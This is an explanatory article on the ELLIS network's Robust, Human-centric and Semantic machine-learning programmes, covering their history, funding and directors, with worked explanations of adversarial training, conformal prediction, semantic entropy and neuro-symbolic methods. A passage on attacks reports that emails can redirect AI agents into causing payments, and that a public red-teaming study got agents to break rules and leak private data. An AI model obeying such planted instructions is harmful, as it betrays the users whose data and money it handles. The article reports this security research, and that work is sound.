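# ELLIS research programmes on robust and trustworthy machine learning

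## What are the ELLIS programmes, and who runs the three on trustworthy machine learning?

The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) is a network of machine-learning researchers in Europe and Israel. Its members work at universities, research institutes and companies rather than in a single laboratory, and ELLIS connects them through a doctoral programme, local research sites and sixteen research programmes. Each programme is a group of researchers from different countries who meet at workshops on one theme. Three of the sixteen deal with whether people can rely on what machine learning produces: Robust Machine Learning; Human-centric Machine Learning; and Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning.

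A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a learning procedure has adjusted to fit examples, called its *training data*. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For instance, a model may learn to sort X-rays from ones that doctors have labelled, but the hospital may then buy a new scanner whose images look different. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs.

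### From an open letter to a network

ELLIS began with an open letter that European AI scientists published in April 2018. The letter, reproduced in slides by ELLIS (2021), was about competitiveness. Most of the top laboratories were in North America, American companies were constantly trying to recruit Europe's best researchers, and investment in China and North America was far larger. The signatories wanted Europe's strongest centres to join forces, and they founded the ELLIS Society in Montreal in December 2018, during NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. Its mission, according to the same slides, is to do the best basic research and create jobs in Europe, so trustworthiness was one research theme among many.

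The society had 274 members in 2019. ELLIS's *Annual Report 2025* lists 1,942, of whom 408 are fellows and 153 are scholars. Fellows are senior researchers nominated by the director of a programme or local site and accepted by a committee. Scholars are more junior researchers, typically assistant professors within ten years of their doctorate. Ordinary membership requires a doctorate, regular publication, a connection to Europe and the endorsement of two existing members from other countries.

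About two fifths of the members belong to a site, and there are two kinds of site. An ELLIS unit is a local group at one or more universities or research institutions, with its own funding and staff. When the first 17 units started, ELLIS (2019) required each to commit at least 1.5 million euros a year for at least five years, a fifth of it for exchanges, joint workshops and other network activities. There are now 41 or 42 units (chapters of the annual report differ), plus an associate unit in Lviv.

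An ELLIS institute is a larger, independent research centre that needs long-term government support and recruits internationally. Only two exist. The first opened in Tübingen in June 2024 with 100 million euros from the Hector Foundation II, according to the German science news service idw (2024). The second opened in Finland in November 2025. Its founding director, Samuel Kaski, also co-directs the Robust programme.

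### How a programme works

ELLIS modelled its programmes on Learning in Machines and Brains, a programme run by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Its fellows each received 30,000 Canadian dollars a year to spend as they liked and met at two workshops. ELLIS wanted to reproduce two effects that its early position paper, *Executive Summary*, attributes to this small network: it advanced the field, and it gave its researchers enough of a voice to bring about Canada's national AI strategy and three new institutes.

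Under ELLIS's guidelines, two or three senior scientists propose a programme in at most five pages and nominate around 10 to 15 colleagues. A programme committee judges the proposal. The fellow committee then vets each nominee separately, so a proposal can succeed even if some nominees are rejected. Several existing fellows score each nominee from 0 to 5, and a successful nominee should reach 4. These fellows must not work in the nominee's country or share the nominee's nationality. Nobody may belong to two funded programmes, because the workshops sometimes run in parallel.

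After that the obligations are light. The programme should hold at least two workshops a year, and each fellow or scholar should attend at least one. The directors' main job is to run these meetings and keep their quality high. The guidelines provide no Canadian-style stipend, and acceptance does not guarantee money even for the workshops.

In practice, then, a programme is a recurring workshop with a vetted membership. Members do their research in their own groups, but a programme can lead to collaborations that would not otherwise have happened. In 2024, for example, the Natural Language Processing programme met at Oberwolfach, a mathematics institute in the Black Forest, and discussions there led to *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, a study of language models as evaluators by Anna Bavaresco and 19 co-authors from eleven institutions. ELLIS presents the study as proof that the format works,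 but it is one good example, and it comes from outside the three programmes on trustworthiness.

Programme directors also have a limited say in who joins the network's upper ranks. In the 2025 call, eleven programmes nominated 35 candidates for fellow or scholar, about a tenth of the total. Existing and proposed units nominated the rest.

### Selection and money

Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal deep-learning pioneer, led the review that chose the first programmes, with help from the CIFAR programme that had served as their model. The review selected 11, including Robust and Human-centric, and ELLIS announced them at a meeting in San Sebastián in 2019. The German state of Baden-Württemberg provided one million euros, enough for each programme to hold one workshop in 2019 and two in 2020. If the money was spent only on these 33 workshops, each received roughly 30,000 euros. By comparison, a single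 ELLIS unit had to secure 1.5 million euros a year.

The European Union then awarded 12 million euros to ELISE, a network that grew out of ELLIS and was coordinated by Aalto University in Finland. Besides workshops, the money had to cover doctoral training, support for small companies and other work. ELISE also funded the fellow programmes, and fellows' appointments were guaranteed only until that funding ended in 2024, according to ELLIS's *Fellows* page. The number of programmes rose from 11 to 16 during the project, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the EU's own record of the results.

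Since ELISE closed in August 2024, each programme has been expected to pay for workshops from its own funds. In 2025 the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and, once again, Baden-Württemberg's science ministry helped with several of them. ELLIS is also reviewing the whole arrangement, and in September 2025 it began asking programme directors how effective and relevant the programmes were. It has no open call for new programmes.

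### The three programmes and their directors

All nine founding directors were still in post in the 2025 annual report. The three programmes together had 44 of the 265 programme members.

| Programme | Launched | Directors, then and now | Members, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Machine Learning | September 2019 | Chris Holmes (Oxford, Alan Turing Institute); Samuel Kaski (Aalto, ELLIS Institute Finland); Yee Whye Teh (Oxford, DeepMind) | 16 |
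| Human-centric Machine Learning | September 2019 | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante); Plamen Angelov (Lancaster); Adrian Weller (Cambridge, Alan Turing Institute) | 14 |
| Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning | December 2020 | Volker Tresp (LMU Munich, Siemens); Kristian Kersting (TU Darmstadt); Paolo Frasconi (Florence) | 14 |

The launch dates in the table differ from those on ELLIS's own programme pages. The pages for *Robust Machine Learning* and *Human-centric Machine Learning* give "January 9, 2019", and the page for *Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning* gives "January 12, 2020". The annual report repeats these January dates. Almost certainly the day and month were reversed, and the real dates are 1 September 2019 and 1 December 2020. ELLIS (2020) dated the launch of the original eleven programmes to September 2019 when Natural Language Processing became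 the twelfth in October 2020. The Semantic programme was the thirteenth, so it cannot have started in January 2020, and the press release announcing it (ELLIS, 2020) is dated 1 December. The *Multimodal Learning Systems* page has the same error, giving "January 10, 2021" for a programme that was still missing from ELLIS's list in April 2021.

ELLIS said in December 2019 that it had set up the programmes in March of that year. This earlier date probably comes from the state cabinet's approval of the million euros, which ELLIS's *Baden Württemberg’s Minister President Winfried Kretschmann receives Europe's leading AI researchers* (2019) dates to 26 March.

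**Robust Machine Learning** is the programme closest to engineering safety. According to its founding text, models should still perform well in settings unlike those of their training, under adversarial manipulation, and on data that are unbalanced, messy or of mixed kinds. The programme also covers verification, meaning ways to check and measure a model's robustness, and it lists health, environmental science, autonomous vehicles and industrial control as uses. Its early fellows included Yarin Gal, Zoubin Ghahramani, Pushmeet Kohli, Isabel Valera and Aki Vehtari.

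According to ELLIS, the programme held its first workshop in Espoo, Finland, in September 2023. This was four years after the launch and well after the period covered by Baden-Württemberg's funding. The pandemic presumably caused part of the delay. Two more workshops followed in 2024, in Helsinki in June and in Oxford in July, matching the pace set out in the guidelines.

**Human-centric Machine Learning** focuses on the people algorithms make decisions about. Its founders listed four harms: discrimination against minorities, manipulation of people's decisions, the spread of misinformation, and growing polarisation. The programme aims for decisions that are transparent, fair and interpretable, that someone is accountable for, and that lawyers and engineers can certify and verify. This requires expertise beyond computer science, and the early fellows included two legal scholars, Lilian Edwards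 and Karen Yeung, alongside machine-learning researchers such as Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, Krishna Gummadi and Chris Russell. The programme held a workshop in Alicante in 2026, and a reading group for doctoral students and postdocs meets under its name.

**Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning** studies learning "at the human abstraction level", where a system works with entities, concepts and the relations between them instead of raw pixels or strings of text. Typical topics are knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as which city is the capital of which country, and inductive logic programming, in which a computer works out logical rules from examples. The programme also covers neuro-symbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. The mission text mentions neither safety nor trust. The link to trustworthiness is the word "interpretable" in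 the title, because people can read and check a rule about named concepts far more easily than a table of a million weights.

The programme started with 13 fellows and two scholars. Participating institutions included KU Leuven, Imperial College London, the University of Bologna, the Technion in Israel and two companies, Siemens and Facebook. It held a meeting at Oberwolfach in February 2024, which Baden-Württemberg again funded.

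ELLIS describes seven programme workshops and symposia in its 2025 annual report, but none carries the name of any of the three programmes. The closest in subject was a symposium on the mathematical foundations of trustworthy learning, held in Ascona, Switzerland, in October, but the report does not name the programme that organised it. Human-centric Machine Learning featured in a series of online talks that ELLIS ran for the United Nations' AI for Good initiative. The annual doctoral symposium, held in Warsaw in August, had "Robust AI" as its theme, but the Warsaw unit organised it rather than one of the programmes. Nearly 180 people attended, and Oliver was among the speakers.

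### Neighbouring projects and safety work elsewhere in ELLIS

EU projects that draw on the same people have much larger budgets. ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is the closest in theme. It started in 2022 under the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken and covers robustness guarantees, learning from data that stay private, and human oversight. The European Commission extended it by a year, to the end of August 2026 (Engel, 2025, *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*), and that term has now ended. ELIAS, an 11-million-euro project with 35 partners, concerns AI for sustainability, and part of its research is on fairness and privacy. ELLIOT has 25 million euros until June 2029 to build open models that handle video, text and sensor data together and keep working when the data are noisy or change over time. The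 three projects held a joint workshop on large general-purpose models in Thessaloniki in summer 2025, and all three fund visits between researchers. ELSA alone has supported 90 research visits across the ELLIS network. The most direct tie to one of the three ELLIS programmes is the Human-centric reading group, which ELLIS and ELLIOT now run together from Alicante.

Some of the network's most visible work on AI safety has no connection with the three programmes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, commissioned by the UK government and written by more than 100 experts led by Bengio, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*, Maksym Andriushchenko, a principal investigator at the institute, was one of the report's three chapter leads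 and oversaw the sections on current and future capabilities. Bernhard Schölkopf, the institute's scientific director, served as a senior adviser. He also directs an ELLIS programme outside the three, on interactive learning and causal models. ELLIS units also collaborate on safety research. In 2025, for example, researchers from the Amsterdam and Modena units published a paper on making models that link images and text more aware of unsafe content.

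## How does the Robust programme deal with attacks, changed data and uncertainty?

The Robust programme's three workshops so far show what interests its members. For the first, in Espoo in September 2023, ELLIS (2023) invited posters on deliberate manipulation of models and data, distribution shift, and measuring how uncertain a system is. It also invited posters on verification and on legal questions, such as who is liable when somebody hacks a model. The talks covered fewer topics, and none of the nine titles mentions attacks. Two of the three keynote speakers, Aaditya Ramdas and Emmanuel Candès, are statisticians who work on giving predictions reliable error rates without assuming that the underlying model is correct. The third, Kevin Murphy, spoke about models that keep adapting after deployment.

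The Helsinki workshop in June 2024 had the same topic list and a similar character. ELLIS lists Peter Grünwald, Tamara Broderick and Jeremias Knoblauch among its speakers, all of whom work on statistical inference. By contrast, most talks at the Oxford workshop a month later were about large language models, and attacks were a significant topic.

ELLIS lists no workshop by the programme since then, though local units still hold events on similar subjects. In March 2026 ELLIS Oxford held an evening of two lectures on robustness and safety. Yarin Gal spoke about hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), and Lin Li spoke about trustworthy systems for high-stakes uses. ELLIS Oxford's *Events* also lists an October session on alignment and on making models forget things they have learned.

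The Paris and Oxford units are due to hold a workshop on 12 December 2026 at the NeurIPS conference in Paris. According to ELLIS's *Foundations of LLM Post-Training in Changing Environments* (2026), it will cover what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a language model as its tasks, data and feedback change. One worry is that later training could undo safe behaviour from earlier training. NeurIPS's *ELLIS Workshop on the Foundations of LLM Post-Training in Changing Environments* (2026) names five organisers, none of whom is a director of the Robust programme. ELLIS's *Symposium on Mathematical Foundations of Trustworthy Learning* (2025) lists a programme other than Robust, on the theory of learning machines, as the partner for the 2025 symposium in Ascona.

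### Attacks

The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while training it and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT gave the idea its standard form in 2017:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's adjustable numbers. The loss measures how wrong the model is. The inner step searches for the small change δ that makes the loss as large as possible, with no pixel value changing by more than ε. The outer step adjusts θ to reduce that worst-case loss. Because the search runs again for every batch of images, adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. It protects mainly against the kind and size of change that the search covered.

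For years it was hard to tell which defences worked, because developers tested their own and many of these later failed against attacks designed specifically for them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore applies a standard set of attacks to every model. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. An undefended classifier can score above 99% on the original photographs and close to zero on the altered ones.

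CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party tracker, lists a record accuracy of 71.1% for a model from 2023, up from 66.1% for one from 2021. But the tracker has only three entries and misses later results, such as the roughly 74% that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. Even at 74%, a classifier under attack mislabels about one photograph in four on what is otherwise one of the easiest tasks in computer vision.

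Text is harder to defend than images because an attacker can type anything, so there is no natural limit ε on the size of a change. At the Oxford workshop, Roberta Raileanu of Meta presented a counterpart to adversarial training for language models. An automated search collects varied prompts that make a model misbehave, and developers then train the model further on them. In Raileanu's experiments, this made models safer without reducing their general ability.

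At the same workshop, Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, argued that jailbreaking the chatbots of 2024 was no practical threat, but that real security problems would begin as soon as models did more than chat. For example, if an assistant can read a person's email and make payments, a stranger could send an email that redirects the assistant and causes the person to lose money.

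Later evidence on agents supports this. Andy Zou and colleagues, in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), invited the public to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) got an agent to break its rules, for instance by releasing private data. But attackers can keep trying, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much safer. The other half of Geiping's argument was explicitly about the models of its time, and it weakens as chatbots become able to give expert help with something dangerous.

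### Changed data and wrong models

Most failures don't involve an attacker. A model used in a hospital can become unreliable because the patients get older, for example. Ramdas's keynote in Espoo was about measuring uncertainty under such shifts. The best-known tool for this is *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. It turns a single prediction into a range or a set of possible answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate.

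Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and the hospital accepts an error rate of 10%. The staff take 99 past patients whose data was not used in training and record how far off each prediction was. The 90th smallest of these errors, which are called calibration scores, might be 2.5 days. The range for each new patient is then the prediction plus or minus 2.5 days.

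The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, so the range contains the true value 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is bad, but the ranges will then be wide.

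However, the 90% is an average over all patients, so a shift in the mix of patients can lower it. Suppose the ranges contain the truth for 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones. When a tenth of the patients are hard cases, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If the hospital opens a specialist ward and half of its patients become hard cases, the average falls to 70%, although the model hasn't changed and staff can't see the drop from its output.

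*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, 2019) corrects for this by giving each calibration score a weight, which is the density of such cases in the new data divided by their density in the calibration data. In the hospital, an easy case gets 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and a hard case gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so a hard case counts nine times as much. Instead of counting up to the 90th score, the staff add up weights until they reach 90% of the total. The total includes the new patient's own weight, which the method treats as belonging to an infinitely large error. If that weight is more than 10% of the total, the range becomes infinite, which is useless to the hospital but doesn't overstate what the data can support.

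A test of this method used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, divided at random 5,000 times. Ordinary conformal prediction, set to 90%, produced ranges that contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised the second figure to 90.8%. It also made the results vary more from one division to the next, because it in effect relies on fewer cases. A common rule of thumb estimates that smaller number by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that rule, 90 easy and 10 hard calibration cases are equivalent to only 36 equally weighted ones.

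This was a favourable test because the researchers had created the shift themselves and knew the exact weights. A hospital would have to estimate the weights from the new patients' records, and the coverage would then depend on how accurate the estimate was. *KMM-CP* (2026), which develops a practical method of this kind, gives two further conditions. The first is that the relation between a patient's data and the outcome must stay the same, which would not hold if a new treatment shortened stays. The second is that every kind of new case must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data, which would not hold if the hospital admitted children for the first time.

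Weighting is now the standard tool for this kind of shift, according to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), and research has moved on to strengthening its guarantee. The usual 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one. The paper gives ranges whose guarantee holds with high probability for that one set, even when the weights are estimated. It also shows that cruder guarantees can waste much of the data. In one example, the weight is 21 for a small group and 0.99 for everyone else. A guarantee based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is, although the small group makes up only about 1% of the new cases.

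Conformal prediction can work with a wrong model, but Bayesian statistics is less forgiving. A Bayesian multiplies a prior, meaning how plausible each candidate model is in advance, by the likelihood, meaning how probable that candidate makes the observed data. If every candidate is wrong, the result can still settle on a poor one with great confidence as data accumulate. The *power posterior* reduces the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η below one:

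power posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(data given θ)^η, with 0 < η < 1

With η = 0.5, a thousand independent observations count as five hundred, so confidence grows more slowly and several imperfect candidate models remain plausible for longer. Too low a value discards good information, and no value can correct a wrong model. Grünwald, who gave the first talk in Helsinki, and Chris Holmes, one of the programme's directors, have both proposed ways of choosing η.

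### Do causal features survive a shift?

A more ambitious idea is to build models that a shift does not harm. Isabel Valera's talk in Espoo was about using causality to make models robust. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from past smoking, which is a cause, and from high blood pressure, which is often a consequence. In a region where doctors treat blood pressure more aggressively, the link between blood pressure and diabetes weakens, but smoking still affects the body in the same way. A model that uses only causes should therefore keep working.

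In theory, a model that predicts an outcome only from its direct causes is robust to changed data, under strong assumptions. The data must include all the direct causes, and the shift must not change the mechanism that produces the outcome. Even then, the model is guaranteed only the best worst-case result when features may change by any amount. Under a mild shift, a model that also uses the outcome's consequences may do much better.

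Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train a model in some and test it in another. They sorted the features of each task using published research and expert advice. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were clearly causal, including education and past smoking. Another 13 were arguably causal, such as current weight, which affects diabetes but is also affected by its treatment. Six were consequences of diabetes. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 460,000 to check it.

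Models with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, both in the original domain and in the new one. In seven tasks, their accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain than that of the causal models. The causal models had a smaller fall in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they gave the most common answer every time. Specialised causal learning methods, which Nastl and Hardt could run on eight of the tasks, did no better than standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

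The exception was a task of predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly, where removing one feature improved accuracy in the new domain. That feature was the skill the question tested, which is plainly a cause of the answer, so the result does not support the case for relying on causal features.

Two replies in 2025 defended the theory by questioning whether its conditions held. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets where the causal models had performed especially badly. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the outcome, while many non-causal features were stable. Either the labels were wrong or hidden factors were affecting these relations. A simulation with one causal feature and several others showed that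 the causal model does perform best when the shift reverses the effect of the other features.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to hidden factors that influence both the features and the outcome. If an unrecorded factor of this kind differs between regions, even the relation between causes and outcome can change. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions because it carries information about the missing factor.

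Both explanations are plausible, but they defend the theory better than its practical use. An engineer with an ordinary table of data usually cannot tell whether it contains all the causes. Nastl and Hardt doubted that real data meet the theory's assumptions but never disputed its mathematics. Under both explanations, these data do not meet the assumptions.

A later paper, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026), gives a more useful answer to when causal knowledge helps. It considers a team with plenty of old data, n labelled examples from the new setting, and several candidate models, each using a different set of features that might be stable. In linear problems, the team can reliably find the best candidate if the others are worse by at least roughly log(number of candidates) / n, provided there is enough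 old data and the inputs have not moved too far. If the margin is much smaller, no procedure can reliably exploit the difference. Large shifts in the underlying mechanisms create large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when an engineer expects a big change and can label a few new cases. For the milder shifts in many everyday datasets, using all the features is a sensible default.

### Language models that do not know

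Language models pose a different problem of uncertainty because they can word the same answer in many ways. At the Oxford workshop, Gal, an early fellow of the programme, presented *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The measure had appeared in *Nature* the month before, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which Gal co-authored.

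The method has three steps. First, ask the model the same question several times. Second, sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model or a smaller specialised one can check. Third, work out the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model answers a question about a capital city ten times, each time in different words. Seven answers mean Paris and three mean Rome. Grouping the answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Counting each wording as a separate answer would give ln 10 = 2.30 nats. If all ten answers meant Paris, semantic entropy would fall to zero, but the entropy over wordings would still be 2.30 nats.

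Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models that are now old. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained to spot errors from the model's internal state. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different source than its training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled examples.

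The grouping step can go wrong. One model, asked when a television service started, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

A more serious weakness of semantic entropy is that it can miss errors a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their target was the *confabulation*, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. If a model gives the same false answer five times, its semantic entropy is zero, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average than right ones, 0.115 against 0.060, but entropy distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.58. Classifiers that read the model's internal state scored between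 0.77 and 0.92 on the same test. But they have to learn from labelled answers, so a change in the questions could worsen their performance, as it did in the 2024 experiments.

Daniel Johnson, a doctoral student at Toronto, described another approach in Oxford. During training, the model predicts pairs of independent answers to the same question and can use the first when predicting the second. If the first answer improves its prediction of the second, the model had not fully learned the range of correct answers. The method gives provable confidence intervals, but it requires two independent answers to each question, and the language experiments used synthetic data.

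Semantic entropy may be more useful for small models, which often give very short answers with extreme confidence. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters chose the wrong option, D, and the entropy for the word itself was practically zero. Five repeated attempts gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats). But an option with a probability above 99.9% should come up nearly every time, so the repeated attempts presumably used different settings from the first measurement, which makes the example less convincing.

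*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Sharon Li, another Oxford speaker, is a broader comparison. It tests 16 methods for detecting false answers, including semantic entropy, on 17 datasets that include summaries, computer code and tool use. Access to a model's internal state raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee an improvement. Gathering the evidence, such as repeated answers, often accounted for much of the resources used. How well a method worked depended on the task and the model, so anyone who wants to rely on one has to test it on their own model and questions, and again when either changes.

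## How does the Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable programme make models readable and correctable?

The Semantic programme works with entities, concepts and relations so that people can read the steps between a model's inputs and outputs, whereas the Robust programme's tools work mostly from the inputs and outputs themselves. If a driving model identifies "red light" and "pedestrian" as intermediate steps, an engineer can check them against the video and change a rule that uses them.

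The programme has rarely met. It opened with an online meeting in June 2021, for which ELLIS announced public keynotes by Thomas Kipf of Google Brain on discovering relational structure, Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind on compositional deep learning, and Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT on robots. The Oberwolfach meeting followed in February 2024, and a one-day workshop took place in Helsinki that June. ELLIS added "interpretable and revisable AI via symbolic representations" to the Helsinki topics, which made correction by people an explicit theme. ELLIS lists no later workshop.

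### Facts as triples

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (penicillin, treats, pneumonia). Anyone can read such a triple and delete it if it is wrong. But large graphs have many gaps, so researchers train *embedding models* to estimate which missing triples are probably true. Volker Tresp, one of the programme's directors, published an influential one called RESCAL with Maximilian Nickel and Hans-Peter Kriegel in 2011. It gives every entity i a list of numbers eᵢ and every relation k a square table of numbers Wₖ, and scores a triple like this:

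score(i, k, j) = eᵢᵀ Wₖ eⱼ

The model multiplies each number of the subject by each number of the object, weights each product by the matching entry in the relation's table, and adds up the results. For example, if the first number means "kills bacteria" and the second means "caused by bacteria", penicillin might be (0.9, 0.1) and pneumonia (0.1, 0.8). If the table for "treats" has a 1 where the subject's first number meets the object's second, and 0 elsewhere, then "penicillin treats pneumonia" scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while "pneumonia treats penicillin" scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

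RESCAL's training alternates between improving the entities' numbers and the relations' tables, and 30 to 50 rounds are often enough, according to *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015), which Tresp co-wrote. On several small benchmarks, RESCAL predicted relations as well as or better than Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical rules. RESCAL could also handle whole graphs such as YAGO and DBpedia.

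In a real model, however, the numbers don't come with names like "kills bacteria", so someone who can read the stored facts usually can't tell why the model predicted a new one.

### Rules on top of a network

Neuro-symbolic programs use their readable part to make the prediction. A well-known example is DeepProbLog, a programming language by Robin Manhaeve and colleagues at KU Leuven, one of the institutions in the programme. It treats a neural network's outputs as probabilities of facts, then applies ordinary logic rules to those facts (*DeepProbLog*, 2018).

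The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. The network processes each image separately and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. A person writes the rule that the answer is the sum of the two digits. The training data contain only the images and the sums, without labels for the individual digits.

Say the network thinks the first image is a 0 with probability 0.1, a 1 with 0.7 and a 2 with 0.2. For the second image it gives 0.1 to 1, 0.6 to 2 and 0.3 to 3. Four pairs of digits add up to 3:

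| Pair | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| 3 and 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

The probability of the sum 3 is therefore 0.47. If 3 is the correct answer, training adjusts the network to raise this probability. The pair 1 and 2 contributes 89% of it (0.42 / 0.47), so most of the adjustment pushes the network towards classifying the images as a 1 and a 2.

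*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares this with a plain network that has to learn the sum directly from both images. DeepProbLog learned faster and ended up more accurate, because its network only has to tell ten digits apart, while the plain network has to distinguish 100 pairs of digits. With 30,000 training examples, the gap was significant but not huge.

DeepProbLog can require a lot of computation, because the number of possible combinations grows from 100 for two digits to ten billion for ten. It compiles the rules into a circuit that reuses shared parts of the calculation. This often reduces the computation a lot, but can't always keep it manageable. The method does guarantee that any answer that breaks the rules gets a probability of exactly zero. Another method, the *semantic loss*, needs less computation. It penalises rule-breaking during training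 but doesn't apply the rules afterwards, so the trained model can still give answers that break them.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

Kristian Kersting, another of the directors, has worked on letting people correct a model's reasons as well as its answers. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Patrick Schramowski, Kersting and colleagues trained networks to recognise diseased sugar-beet leaves. The networks classified well, but heat maps of the image regions behind their decisions pointed to the background instead of the leaf tissue. The researchers then had experts mark the irrelevant regions and retrained the networks with a penalty for using them. In its basic form, which Andrew Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, the loss is:

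loss = −Σ y log ŷ + λ Σ (A × ∂(Σ log ŷ) / ∂x)²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y is the correct label and ŷ the model's probabilities. In the second term, A is 1 for every pixel x that the expert marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The derivative measures how strongly the model's output changes when a pixel changes, so the second term grows when the output depends on pixels the expert marked as irrelevant.

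The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts towards the total loss. For example, a network that uses the background might have an ordinary loss of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.40, while one that uses the leaf has 0.12 and 0.02. With λ = 1 the totals are 0.45 and 0.14, so training favours the network that uses the leaf. With λ = 0.1 they are 0.09 and 0.122, so it favours the one that uses the background. The corrected network can score slightly worse on the original photographs, but it should do better on leaves photographed against a different background.

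In 2019, Stefano Teso, who co-wrote the plant study, and Kersting had proposed a simpler variant that doesn't need derivatives. It copies the image several times, fills the irrelevant region with random content and keeps the correct label, so that region no longer helps the model predict the label.

Both methods rely on explanations that reflect what the model does. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that heat maps and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. A retrained plant classifier should therefore also be tested on photos of leaves on new backgrounds, because a better-looking heat map is weak evidence on its own that the retraining worked.

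A person also can't use a pixel mask to express a correction such as "ignore the colour and look at the shape". In 2021, Wolfgang Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting extended the approach to models with named concepts, which let people make such corrections.

### When the concepts mean something else

Correcting a model through its concepts works only if each concept has the meaning its name suggests. Teso has since worked with Emanuele Marconato and others to study how this fails. In a *reasoning shortcut*, a model satisfies the rules and predicts correct labels, but its concepts have the wrong meaning.

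The simplest example uses exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a model sees two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and learns only from the XOR. If it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, all its answers are still right:

| True bits | Bits the model reads | Correct XOR | Model's XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
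| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

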